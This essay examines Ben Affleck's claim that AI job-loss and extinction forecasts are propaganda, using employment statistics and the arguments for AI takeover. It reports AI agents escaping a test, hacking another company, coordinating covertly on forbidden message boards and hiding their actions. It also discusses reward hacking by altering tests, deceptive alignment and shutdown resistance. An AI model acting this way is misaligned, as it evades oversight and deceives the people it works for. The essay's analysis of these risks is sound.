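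More departures followed, which TechCentral's *'There are no adults in the room'* (2026) called an exodus. Two of those leaving, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, were going to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), a reply in The Nation to people who dismiss the danger, mentions them but relies more on what AI systems did that summer than on anyone's testimony. In July, OpenAI admitted that its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own agents. Outside investigators found that some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated on message boards they weren't supposed to have and had tried to hide what they did.

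Seymour answers that "nothing went rogue". OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards and set them hacking exercises, so they hacked, and he thinks the company can't have minded the publicity. The relaxed safeguards and the exercises explain why the agents were good at breaking in, but not why they set up secret message boards or covered up what they had done, which nobody had asked for. Futrelle also points out that OpenAI acknowledged another incident, at a German wiki, only after Reuters had reported it. A company that wanted the world to know how dangerous its agents were wouldn't have waited for Reuters. The evidence from these incidents doesn't show that AI will kill everyone, but readers can assess it without trusting an AI executive.

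The warnings have also hurt the companies. Lennard concedes that AI stocks had fallen in the days before she wrote. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the builders' own admissions when he promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* is the obvious reply to the supposed sales pitch, and any competent marketing department would have expected it. Many of the people giving the warnings may simply believe them, and their employers may have learned to live with the publicity and sometimes use it. That explanation is simpler than supposing the companies judged that investors would be impressed and politicians would do nothing.

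The charge of propaganda therefore looks rather weak against Coxon or Hinton. It is stronger against an executive who mentions extinction to investors without offering an argument, and strongest when the warning comes with a request for rules that would benefit the company.

### Affleck by the same criteria

Affleck had sold Netflix an AI company and was promoting a Netflix film, so his interest is at least as plain as Amodei's. He fits the description of an organised source less well. A publicity tour is organised, but nothing suggests that anyone at Netflix gave him the line about propaganda, and he has been saying similar things since 2024. His method is mixed. He appeals to people's judgement when he invites them to try the tools, but calling a prediction "propaganda" can be name-calling, which means attaching a bad label to something so that people reject it unexamined. The Institute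 for Propaganda Analysis, an American research group, listed name-calling among seven common devices of propagandists in 1937. The sociologist Frederick Lumley wrote at about the same time that propaganda works by "making further thought unnecessary". Calling a forecast propaganda, without giving any other reason to doubt it, gives listeners a way to dismiss it without further thought.

One loaded word in an interview doesn't make Affleck a propagandist. The sale had been public since March, so his listeners at Screentime could have known about it, which put them in the same position as customers reading the plywood poster. His comments in November 2024 and January 2026 are harder to excuse, because he made them while keeping quiet about his company. By Ivy Lee's standard, those comments were closer to propaganda than anything he said at Screentime, though most of them may have been true.

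### What a speaker's interest can show

A claim is worth checking when the person making it has an interest in it, because they may make it whether or not it is true. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance on a given day in the season that a hurricane is coming. The shopkeeper would put up his poster nine times out of ten whether or not one was coming. His poster is therefore worthless as evidence, and the chance is still 10 percent after someone reads it.

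A retired sailor with nothing to sell would also raise the alarm nine times out of ten before a real hurricane, but only two times out of ten when none was coming. Over 100 days, he would give 9 correct warnings and 18 false ones. When he gives a warning, the chance of a hurricane is 9 in 27, or about 33 percent, up from 10 percent. This is a reason to listen to Coxon more closely than to his former employer.

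But the shopkeeper's poster isn't evidence against bad weather either, unless he advertises more when the weather is fine. Serazio hints at something like this when he writes that the AI sales pitch has grown more frenzied as the economics have grown more precarious. If companies talk up the danger because their products are disappointing, then stronger warnings would be slight evidence of weaker AI. But he describes expensive technology with an unproven business model, and technology can be dangerous even if it loses money.

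Assuming a claim is false because the speaker gains from it also leads to a contradiction. Amodei may gain if people think AI could kill everyone, and Zuckerberg and Affleck may gain if people think it couldn't. If gaining from a claim made it false, AI would be both able and unable to kill everyone.

Affleck has himself given the kind of warning he now calls propaganda. In 2024, he predicted that falling costs would hurt the visual effects business, and the same year he filed a patent application in which he promised cheaper effects. Serazio could say of Affleck's warning what he says of the AI companies' warnings, that it also served as an advertisement. But people at the time would have had to look at what was happening to effects artists' jobs, not at the patent application, to prove Affleck wrong about them.

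## Whether AI is destroying jobs, in film and in offices

Coverage of Affleck's interview mixed together three claims about AI and work that could all be true at once. Affleck said that films made with AI employ at least as many people as before. Fore responded with figures showing that the American film industry is losing jobs. The forecast that Affleck called propaganda is about office work, and the size of film crews has little bearing on it.

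AI can augment workers by helping them do their jobs, or displace them by removing the need for them. The same software can do both. Suppose an effects artist who used to spend four days tracing the actors in a shot can now do it in one. If her employer has the same number of shots to deliver, it needs only one artist where it used to need four. If cheaper tracing leads film-makers to order four times as many shots, all four artists keep their jobs. The outcome depends on both what the software can do and how much more of the work customers want once the price falls. An employer can also displace workers without firing anyone, by no longer hiring beginners.

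### More people on each film, fewer people in film

Fore compared Affleck's remark about crews with a loss of 49,000 jobs in film and video production between 2016 and 2026, a fall of 21 percent. The figures are correct and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), which reports employment of 234,000 in February 2016 and 185,200 in February 2026.

They don't contradict Affleck, though. If a country makes ten films one year, each with a crew of 200, and eight films a few years later, each with a crew of 205, the number of jobs falls from 2,000 to 1,640, or by 18 percent, even though every crew has grown. Anyone working on one of the eight films could truthfully say that "more people technically are being employed". Affleck is in much the same position, because he sees only the films that get made.

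A bigger crew can also hide displacement. If each original crew had 30 effects workers and each later crew has 20, the country's effects jobs have fallen from 300 to 160. The crews have added people in other roles, perhaps including some to run the AI tools. Affleck may have had such additions in mind when he said "technically", but he didn't explain.

Testing his claim would require crew numbers for similar films made with and without AI. He gave none, and the government counts jobs in the industry, not people per film. Film credits could provide rough numbers, but they don't show how long each person worked.

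### What shrank the film industry

The monthly figures are more informative than the ten-year comparison, because employment in film rose a long way before it fell.

| Month | Jobs in US film and video production | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 234,000 | Start of Fore's comparison |
| May 2020 | 135,800 | Pandemic closures |
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Highest point of the decade |
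| January 2023 | 233,400 | Four months before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors on strike, writers just back |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | Recovery after the strikes |
| November 2024 | 196,800 | A second slide, with no film strike |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | End of Fore's comparison (preliminary figure) |

The industry has lost about 104,000 jobs, or 36 percent, since its peak, a much worse figure than the one Fore used. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline partly to the strikes, which clearly cut jobs. Employment fell by almost 48,000 between April and October 2023, but more than half of those jobs had returned by the following February. The strikes also can't explain the 52,600 jobs lost between November 2022 and January 2023, when nobody was on strike.

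AI almost certainly didn't cause the fall in film work during these months, though a chart could suggest it did because ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The chatbot was only a few weeks old, too new to have had that effect, and the video generators of the time produced only short, crude clips.

A drop in commissions is a better explanation. Streaming companies ordered huge numbers of series while competing for subscribers, then began to cut back in 2022, when investors wanted profits. This fits the timing of both the first fall and the second in 2024. Production has also moved abroad, to countries like Britain, Canada and Hungary, whose governments refund part of a production's costs there. A thriller shot in Budapest may have a full crew, but most of its jobs won't appear in American statistics. Both explanations are compatible with what Affleck said about crews. The employment figures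 can't show how much each contributed, because they don't record how many films the industry made or where.

AI came into use late in this decline. The industry lost 11,600 jobs between November 2024 and February 2026. If AI caused all of those losses and none of the earlier ones, it would account for about a ninth of the fall since the peak. Even that may be an overestimate, because the February figure is preliminary and the January figure, 200,200 jobs, was slightly higher than the one for November 2024. Most of the roughly 300 titles on which Netflix reported using generative AI in the first half of 2026 probably came too late to affect these numbers.

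Payroll figures leave out many freelancers, who are common on film crews. FRED's *Employment for Information*, a table in the St. Louis Fed's database, includes the self-employed, but it also covers cinemas and sound recording. That wider sector had 532,600 jobs in 2022 and 453,300 in 2025. It lost about 40,600 jobs in 2024 and only 6,900 in 2025. The losses shrank as AI tools improved and spread, when they should have grown if AI were the main cause.

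More recent numbers are mixed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* puts payroll employment in the wider sector at 328,400 in October 2026, down slightly from 330,400 in July. Over the same months, the unemployment rate among people who had last worked in the sector rose from 7.9 percent to 19.3 percent. That rise may overstate job losses, because the rate comes from a household survey that reaches few film workers in any one month, and employers reported adding jobs in October. It will be stronger evidence of job losses if the rate stays near 19 percent through the winter.

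The same source records a jump in productivity that someone could easily mistake for an effect of AI. Output per hour of work in the sector rose by 21 percent in 2023 because the strikes sharply reduced hours of work, while cinemas and distributors kept selling films that crews had already finished.

### Visual effects and post-production

AI seems most likely to displace effects artists among film workers, but Fore's figures mostly leave them out. The American industry classification system puts companies that specialise in editing or computer effects under post-production services, separately from production. The wider sector includes them, but it also covers ticket sellers and record producers. Many effects artists who work on American films live in London, Vancouver or Mumbai, so no American count would include them.

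In 2024, Affleck warned that falling costs would "hammer" the effects business, adding "and it already is", as Berger reported. He also said that "maybe it shouldn't take 1,000 people to render something". He was describing displacement that he thought had already begun, which is hard to reconcile with his 2026 statement that films using AI have "the same number of people". He may have changed his mind, been thinking in 2026 of the people on set, or seen productions spend their savings on extra shots.

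In 2024 he also gave a reason for optimism. If demand and spending held up, he said, studios "should just make more shows", and viewers might get two seasons of *House of the Dragon* in a year. This could keep the number of jobs steady. If AI allowed each of the ten films in the earlier example to manage with 160 people instead of 200, the same wage bill would pay for twelve and a half films and still support 2,000 jobs. But a studio may prefer to keep the savings, and viewers have limited time to watch more. Even if the total holds, the jobs won't all go to the same people, because the extra films need drivers, carpenters and actors as well as effects artists.

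Netflix says its productions have used AI for shots they would otherwise have left out, which gives this optimism some support. If nobody would have paid artists to make a crowd scene, making it with AI takes no job from them. But Netflix has an interest in not appearing to replace people.

The evidence that AI is destroying jobs isn't much better. Berger cites a study of 300 entertainment executives, 75 percent of whom said that AI tools had supported "the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs at their companies". Two organisations that represent artists, the Concept Art Association and the Animation Guild, commissioned it. The percentage is a share of executives, so an executive whose company merged two posts counts the same as one whose company closed a department. The study also dates from 2024 or earlier, before most of the tools that film-makers now use.

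*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists have found AI is holding back employment in graphic design. Graphic designers use some of the same skills and software as effects artists, so this is probably the closest recent evidence on effects jobs. It suggests that Affleck's 2024 warning is a better guide to the effects business than his 2026 reassurance, although he gave no numbers for either.

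Affleck also said in 2024 that if AI does end up replacing everything, films will be among the last things to go, as Berger reported. He was reassuring film-makers, but his view implies that a good deal of other work, possibly including office work, would go first.

### Where "half of white-collar jobs" comes from

Affleck didn't name anyone who had predicted that AI would "wipe out half of white-collar jobs". The phrase probably goes back to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025) paraphrased him as saying that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In the same interview, he was quoted directly as imagining a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

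This forecast is much narrower than the one Affleck dismissed. In an office of 100 people with 20 in entry-level posts, losing half the entry-level posts would eliminate 10 jobs, while losing half of all posts would eliminate 50. Amodei also said "could", and he gave a time period, so the forecast can be checked.

Jim Farley, the head of Ford, did make the broader prediction. He told the Aspen Ideas Festival that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the US", according to TechRadar's *AI will leave a lot of white-collar people behind*. Fortune (2025) reported the speech in early July 2025, about five weeks after Amodei's interview. Farley runs a carmaker and was praising skilled trades at the time, so the theory that AI companies spread such forecasts to advertise their products doesn't fit him well. Affleck repeated the prediction accurately if he had Farley in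 mind, but if he meant Amodei, he was attacking something Amodei hadn't said.

Amodei has since wavered, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May, he was suggesting that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will fill their time with the remaining 10 percent and get about ten times as much done. In June, he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

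His argument in May relied on the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for new uses. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment stays the same only if customers want ten times as much. Demand for software could conceivably grow that much, since most organisations want more programs than they can afford, but this is harder to imagine for tax returns.

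### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI has already reduced some people's chances of getting work comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how susceptible the tasks in each job are to automation by language models.

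They found no sign of mass displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent across the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. However, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

The study's headline number of 19 percent comes from those two figures. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If their numbers had kept pace with the less exposed group, there would have been 110, and 89 is 19 percent less than that. The 19 percent is a gap between two groups, and doesn't mean that a fifth of young office workers lost their jobs. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable shortfall.

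Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues classified occupations using Anthropic's records of what people ask its chatbot, Claude, to do. The fall in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the software. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

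One possible explanation is that recent graduates mostly offer codified knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI companies also use to train their models. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, gained by handling real cases. An experienced accountant, for example, may know which client's figures never add up in March. If employers stop hiring beginners because software can do their tasks, it isn't clear where the next generation of experienced workers will come from. Govaere has the same worry about effects work.

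The 19 percent figure may exaggerate the loss of jobs, because it compares two groups and people can move between them. If each group starts with 100 young workers, and five who would have become programmers take hospital jobs instead, the groups end up with 95 and 105 workers. That is a gap of nearly 10 percent, although everyone has a job. Such moves may explain part of the result, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent. That is still poor, because employment grew in every older age group.

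Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that the two groups had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT existed, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education. It is larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. Critics, including Google economists, objected to the first version of the study as soon as it came out, according to Fortune (2026). Others have since found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. That date slightly weakens the case that AI was responsible, because ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that year.

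But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the most popular rival explanation, that firms stopped hiring because borrowing had become expensive. Rising rates also don't obviously explain why the losses are concentrated in work that people hand over to AI. The researchers claim only to have found a pattern that needs explaining, not to have measured AI's effect. AI is probably part of the explanation, but it could account for anywhere from a little of the pattern to most of it.

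### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

If AI were keeping large numbers of graduates out of work, the unemployment figures should show it. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked the monthly household survey the government uses to calculate the unemployment rate. They focused on June, July and August 2026 because unemployment among new graduates is highest in the summer and AI might by then have been common enough at work to have an effect.

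Fairlie and Wu found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. They then added people who said they wanted a job but whom the official rate leaves out. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

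The result is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't counted in the exposed occupations, but she isn't unemployed either. A household survey also includes few recent graduates, so it could easily miss a modest rise in unemployment, but it probably wouldn't miss one close to the level Amodei described.

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, took a broader measure by tracking the "occupational mix", the share of all workers in each occupation. If clerks fall from 40 to 35 in every 100 workers and nurses rise from 60 to 65, the mix has changed by five points. The researchers wrote for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, they would expect fewer people in the occupations most at risk. They found the mix broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. It was changing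 much as it did when personal computers arrived in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). In a later update, they reached the same conclusion and also found that people from jobs highly exposed to AI weren't staying unemployed for longer, according to the news digest Briefly.

This method can detect an occupation shrinking relative to others, but not a change in who works in it. If accountancy firms keep their senior staff and stop hiring trainees, accountants may make up nearly the same share of the workforce for years. The Yale result is therefore good evidence against mass displacement, but it reveals little about the effect on beginners.

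Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, agrees with the Yale researchers more than with his chief executive. In a July 2026 analysis, he compared people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates with people in less exposed jobs. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment had not worsened for the first group relative to the second. McCrory thinks this is because AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged": it does some parts of a job very well and others badly. There is no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue for which Claude handles every task. McCrory did see weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but he wrote that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. A company that wanted everyone to believe its product was about to replace them would be unlikely to publish that forecast.

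### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Counting the layoffs that employers attribute to AI is less reliable, though it seems more direct. Lichtenberg reported on 4 December that Goldman's economists had counted 208,000 such layoffs at companies between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026), so the layoffs they attribute to AI are around 0.3 percent of the usual monthly total.

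The count includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which matters a lot if AI mostly affects hiring. It may also include layoffs that have little to do with AI, since executives would rather tell investors that the company is modernising than that sales are poor. Goldman's model, which doesn't depend on what companies say, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

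The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 in May 2026, about 40 percent of all cuts announced that month, and 1,265 in October. A few large companies can greatly change a month's total, and the reasons employers commonly give for cuts change over time, so a lower count doesn't mean AI has become less capable.

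Goldman also estimated that building data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, had added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022, relative to the usual trend. Lichtenberg warns that the two figures aren't comparable, because one is a count of announcements and the other an estimate of jobs above a trend, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that AI has created jobs overall. The construction work also ends when the building is finished, and a laid-off copywriter can't easily become an electrician.

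Goldman analyst Sarah Dong nevertheless wrote that AI's impact on the labour market has become "increasingly visible in recent months", as quoted in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). The bank sees it mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August, it had described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Both descriptions fit the payroll evidence, and neither implies the loss of anywhere near half of white-collar jobs.

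### Forecasts that haven't come due

Amodei's forecast was for some time between May 2026 and May 2030. The fastest version was wrong, since unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, not 10 percent, but the slowest version still has more than three years left.

Present data can count against a forecast only if the forecast implies something about the present. Suppose one economist expects AI never to displace more than 5 percent of office workers, and another expects it to displace 30 percent, nearly all of them in 2029. Both would expect 2026 to look fairly normal, so a normal 2026 doesn't help in choosing between them. It does count against a third economist who expected half of entry-level office jobs to disappear at a steady rate over the five years from May 2025. At that rate, about 15 percent would have gone by November 2026, and the unemployment surveys show no sign of a loss on that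 scale.

The second economist's view is worth taking seriously. The tools that offices will use in 2029 don't exist yet, and only a quarter of American workplaces use AI at all, according to the Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg cites. Employers have also tended to automate in bursts. Clerks, secretaries and machine operators lost ground during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never regained it. A manager has little reason to dismiss a competent clerk until a bad year forces her to cut somebody, and afterwards she finds that the office can manage with software.

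Based on this pattern, Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimated in October that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. The bank expects one more year of little hiring and little firing before the larger effects begin. The McKinsey Global Institute projects that between 6 and 16 million Americans may have to change occupation by 2035. Both forecasts cover all workers, not just those in offices, and people who change occupation aren't necessarily out of work for long. The forecasts are much more moderate than Farley's, but they still describe a great deal of disruption.

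The weaker hiring of young people can support either view of the future. Axios described a sequence in 2025 in which companies would first stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and only then dismiss staff. The payroll study's findings look rather like the start of that sequence. If the gap for young workers kept growing by four points every eleven months, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, which is less than half but not drastically less. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) decline to make any such projection in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, writing that they don't know whether the trend will "accelerate, stabilize, or reverse".

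It could well stabilise. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat is shrinking but the bun, the work of checking and supervising, is growing because AI's output creates more of it. He expects AI to change office work as cranes changed construction, where people still put up skyscrapers but no longer carry the steel. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg also quotes, adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having people to boss around and someone to share the blame. He is half joking, but organisations do change more slowly than software.

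A forecaster who says the losses will come later can go on saying so indefinitely, though Amodei at least set a date. Goldman's theory could be tested earlier, because it implies that the next recession will hit office jobs exposed to AI harder than others and that many of the lost jobs won't come back. The bank doesn't expect a recession in 2027, but American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to grow by 90,000.

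## Whether AI could cause human extinction

Along with a forecast about jobs, Affleck called the prediction that AI is "going to kill us all" propaganda. The prediction is that AI systems will escape human control and kill every human. A government killing people with AI weapons would be a different danger, as would machines taking charge while people survived. People can eventually check a jobs forecast against payroll records, but nobody would be alive to confirm a prediction of extinction, so people have to judge it from arguments and from how AI systems behave now.

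### Paperclips, a broom and Skynet

The philosopher Nick Bostrom invented the paperclip-making AI that Affleck alluded to. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose programmers mistakenly gave it the goal of making paperclips. It resists every attempt to change that goal and turns the whole Earth, then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. It isn't hostile to people, but they live on land and use energy that could go into paperclips.

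The story illustrates two ideas. One is that intelligence can serve any goal, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant chemist, for example, can make medicines or poisons. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could equally well have serving humanity as its only goal, with no desire to revolt.

The other idea is that most goals make power useful. A machine that makes paperclips and one that tries to prove a hard theorem have little in common, but both could use more computers and electricity, and neither can finish if somebody switches it off. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* describes this pattern, in which different final goals lead to the same intermediate one, such as taking over the Earth's resources.

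Bostrom added that such a machine would resist any change to its goal. If it judges every option by how many paperclips will result, it will reject a new goal because adopting it would lead to fewer paperclips. He saw this as partly good news, since a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly for the same reason. But programmers who gave a superintelligence the wrong goal might be unable to correct it.

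The thought experiment doesn't predict that anyone will build a paperclip machine, and it gives no date or probability. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the idea, explains that the goal is deliberately unlikely and has none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning a war. Bostrom thought people would minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other dangers.

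In October, Affleck told GQ that AI is not going "to turn on Skynet", according to Celebitchy. Skynet is the military computer network in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war against humanity. Many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction would agree with him about that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic of them, told a conference in 2016 that AI run amok would look less like the Terminator than like the broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life, as Conn (2016) reported in *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*. The broom floods the room because Mickey told it to fetch water and doesn't know how to stop it, not because it wants to harm him.

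(Skynet isn't completely different, though. In the second film it attacks after its operators try to switch it off, which is roughly what Bostrom's reasoning would lead one to expect.)

### The argument in four premises

The case for taking extinction seriously doesn't depend on paperclips. In its usual form it has four premises:

1. AI systems may come to exceed humans in the abilities that give power, such as planning, persuasion and scientific research.
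2. Their goals may not be the ones their makers intended.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to escape human control.
4. Competition may lead people to build and use such systems anyway, before they know how to make them safe.

If all four are true, the likely result is what Paul Christiano calls an AI takeover. Christiano developed the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Wells (2026), *Driverless*, an account of Christiano's November 2026 lectures in Toronto, he describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

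For humans to go extinct, the systems in charge would also have to kill everyone or make the planet uninhabitable. Bostrom's machine does this because it has a use for everything. A system that still needed human workers, or gave even a little weight to human survival, might not do this. Christiano said it was "reasonably likely many people would die", which is well short of extinction.

### People with AI against AI alone

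The best objection to the first premise comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think "intelligence" is too vague to measure on one scale, and that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people have always gained power from tools and that AI is another tool, so AI should be compared with people who are using AI. They doubt that AI will outdo such people at many real tasks, except where speed decides the result. For example, they predict that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than trained teams, because chance limits how well anyone can do it.

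They concede that chess is different, since a human partner can now do little better than play whatever the computer suggests. If the same happens in research or business planning, "people with AI" will mean AI plus a person who approves decisions they can't understand. The comparison also holds only if the AI helping people works in their interest. An AI with the same fault as the system they are guarding against won't help them much.

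AI's abilities have also improved since 2025. Christiano points to hundreds of new mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Proving new theorems is original research, which is one of the abilities in question. The first premise looks fairly plausible, though nobody has shown that skill at mathematics carries over to running a company or deceiving a government.

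### High scores and intended goals

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to the second premise in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He found it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to conquer the world and too stupid to realise that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point more practically. They argue that if a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

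The usual reply is that a machine can understand what people want without acting on it. Geoffrey Hinton said at the Toronto lectures, which he hosted, that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are "two very different things" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

Developers train a modern language model by having it attempt tasks and adjusting it to make whatever scored well more likely, rather than by typing in a goal. Suppose they reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. They may end up with a model that tries to write sound code, or with one that does whatever makes the tests pass. The two behave identically as long as writing sound code is the only way to pass. Their behavior differs once the model finds that it can change the tests, and by then it may be able to explain, if asked, that its developers would disapprove.

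Narayanan and Kapoor's robot fails its early trials because it doesn't hide anything. A harder case is a system that behaves well while people are checking it and badly once it has enough power. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens by quoting a scenario of this kind from the forecast *AI 2027*. In it, a superintelligence waits until its makers think they have solved the problem, brings years of prosperity, and then exterminates them.

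Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it "a mere engineering problem". People checking a model can examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to help, which may be enough. But nobody can yet reliably read a large model's goals from its internals, so the second premise could still be true.

### Why a program might resist being switched off

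Humans like power partly because it helped their ancestors survive and have children. Software has no such ancestry, which raises the question of why it would care about being switched off. Richard Seymour objects to the premise that it would, complaining that the word "goal", a figure of speech from engineering, has turned into a real motive.

But the argument doesn't require a motive in the human sense. A chess program protects its queen because it seldom wins after losing the queen. Similarly, an AI agent planning a long task might avoid being switched off because it can't finish the task if someone stops it.

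A better objection is that most tasks are small. An agent that books a flight gains nothing from controlling the world's electricity. The premise is convincing only for systems that pursue open-ended aims over a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that systems trained to maximise a single score over long periods are notorious for going wrong. They mention a boat-racing program that learned to circle in one spot, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. They expect such systems to be useless in the real world more often than dangerous, and companies won't keep paying for useless systems.

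That is probably right about the boat. But AI companies are trying to sell agents that can work unattended for longer and on vaguer instructions, and the premise applies best to such agents.

### Racing and regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a good answer to the fourth premise. Companies in many industries, including meatpacking, steamboats and aviation, cut corners on safety until regulators penalized unsafe firms. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race either, because a country that allows unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself.

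In those industries, however, regulators learned from a long series of accidents that the rest of society survived. If an AI system concealed its faults until it was powerful, regulators wouldn't have those earlier accidents to learn from. If it then escaped control, it would harm people everywhere, whichever country had built it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is reasonable for an essay on civilian technology, but armies may be the least willing to slow down.

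Christiano's position shows that the race is a choice. He thinks AI companies should stop improving their training methods for now because their security is too weak to prevent rivals from stealing those methods. Constantin reports that Christiano admitted few people share this view but thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. The fourth premise is true only if these people, and others like them, don't agree to pause.

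### "Another form of computing"

Affleck's phrase can serve as an argument that people will keep control of AI, because AI is a form of computing and people have kept control of computers so far.

AI is a form of computing, which is consistent with all four premises because they are about computer programs. Bostrom's paperclip machine is software too. People have also lost control of programs that had no intelligence. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released one that he meant to spread quietly across the early internet, but a design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled thousands of computers.

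Being a program makes an AI system safer in some ways, because its makers can pause it or run the same test on it a thousand times, which they couldn't do to a dangerous person. But it also makes the system harder to stop. Bostrom noted that an artificial mind is very easy to copy, so by the time someone tries to shut it down, another copy may be running elsewhere.

Affleck's tools run only when an editor uses them, while an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. Both are forms of computing, but they can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

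Narayanan and Kapoor give a much stronger version of the idea. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

They first argue that adoption is slow. A laboratory may invent a new method quickly, but other people have to turn it into products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Electric dynamos did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous.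 One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its makers tested it, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was less useful to doctors who hadn't yet noticed the infection. These delays give people time to find faults and write rules.

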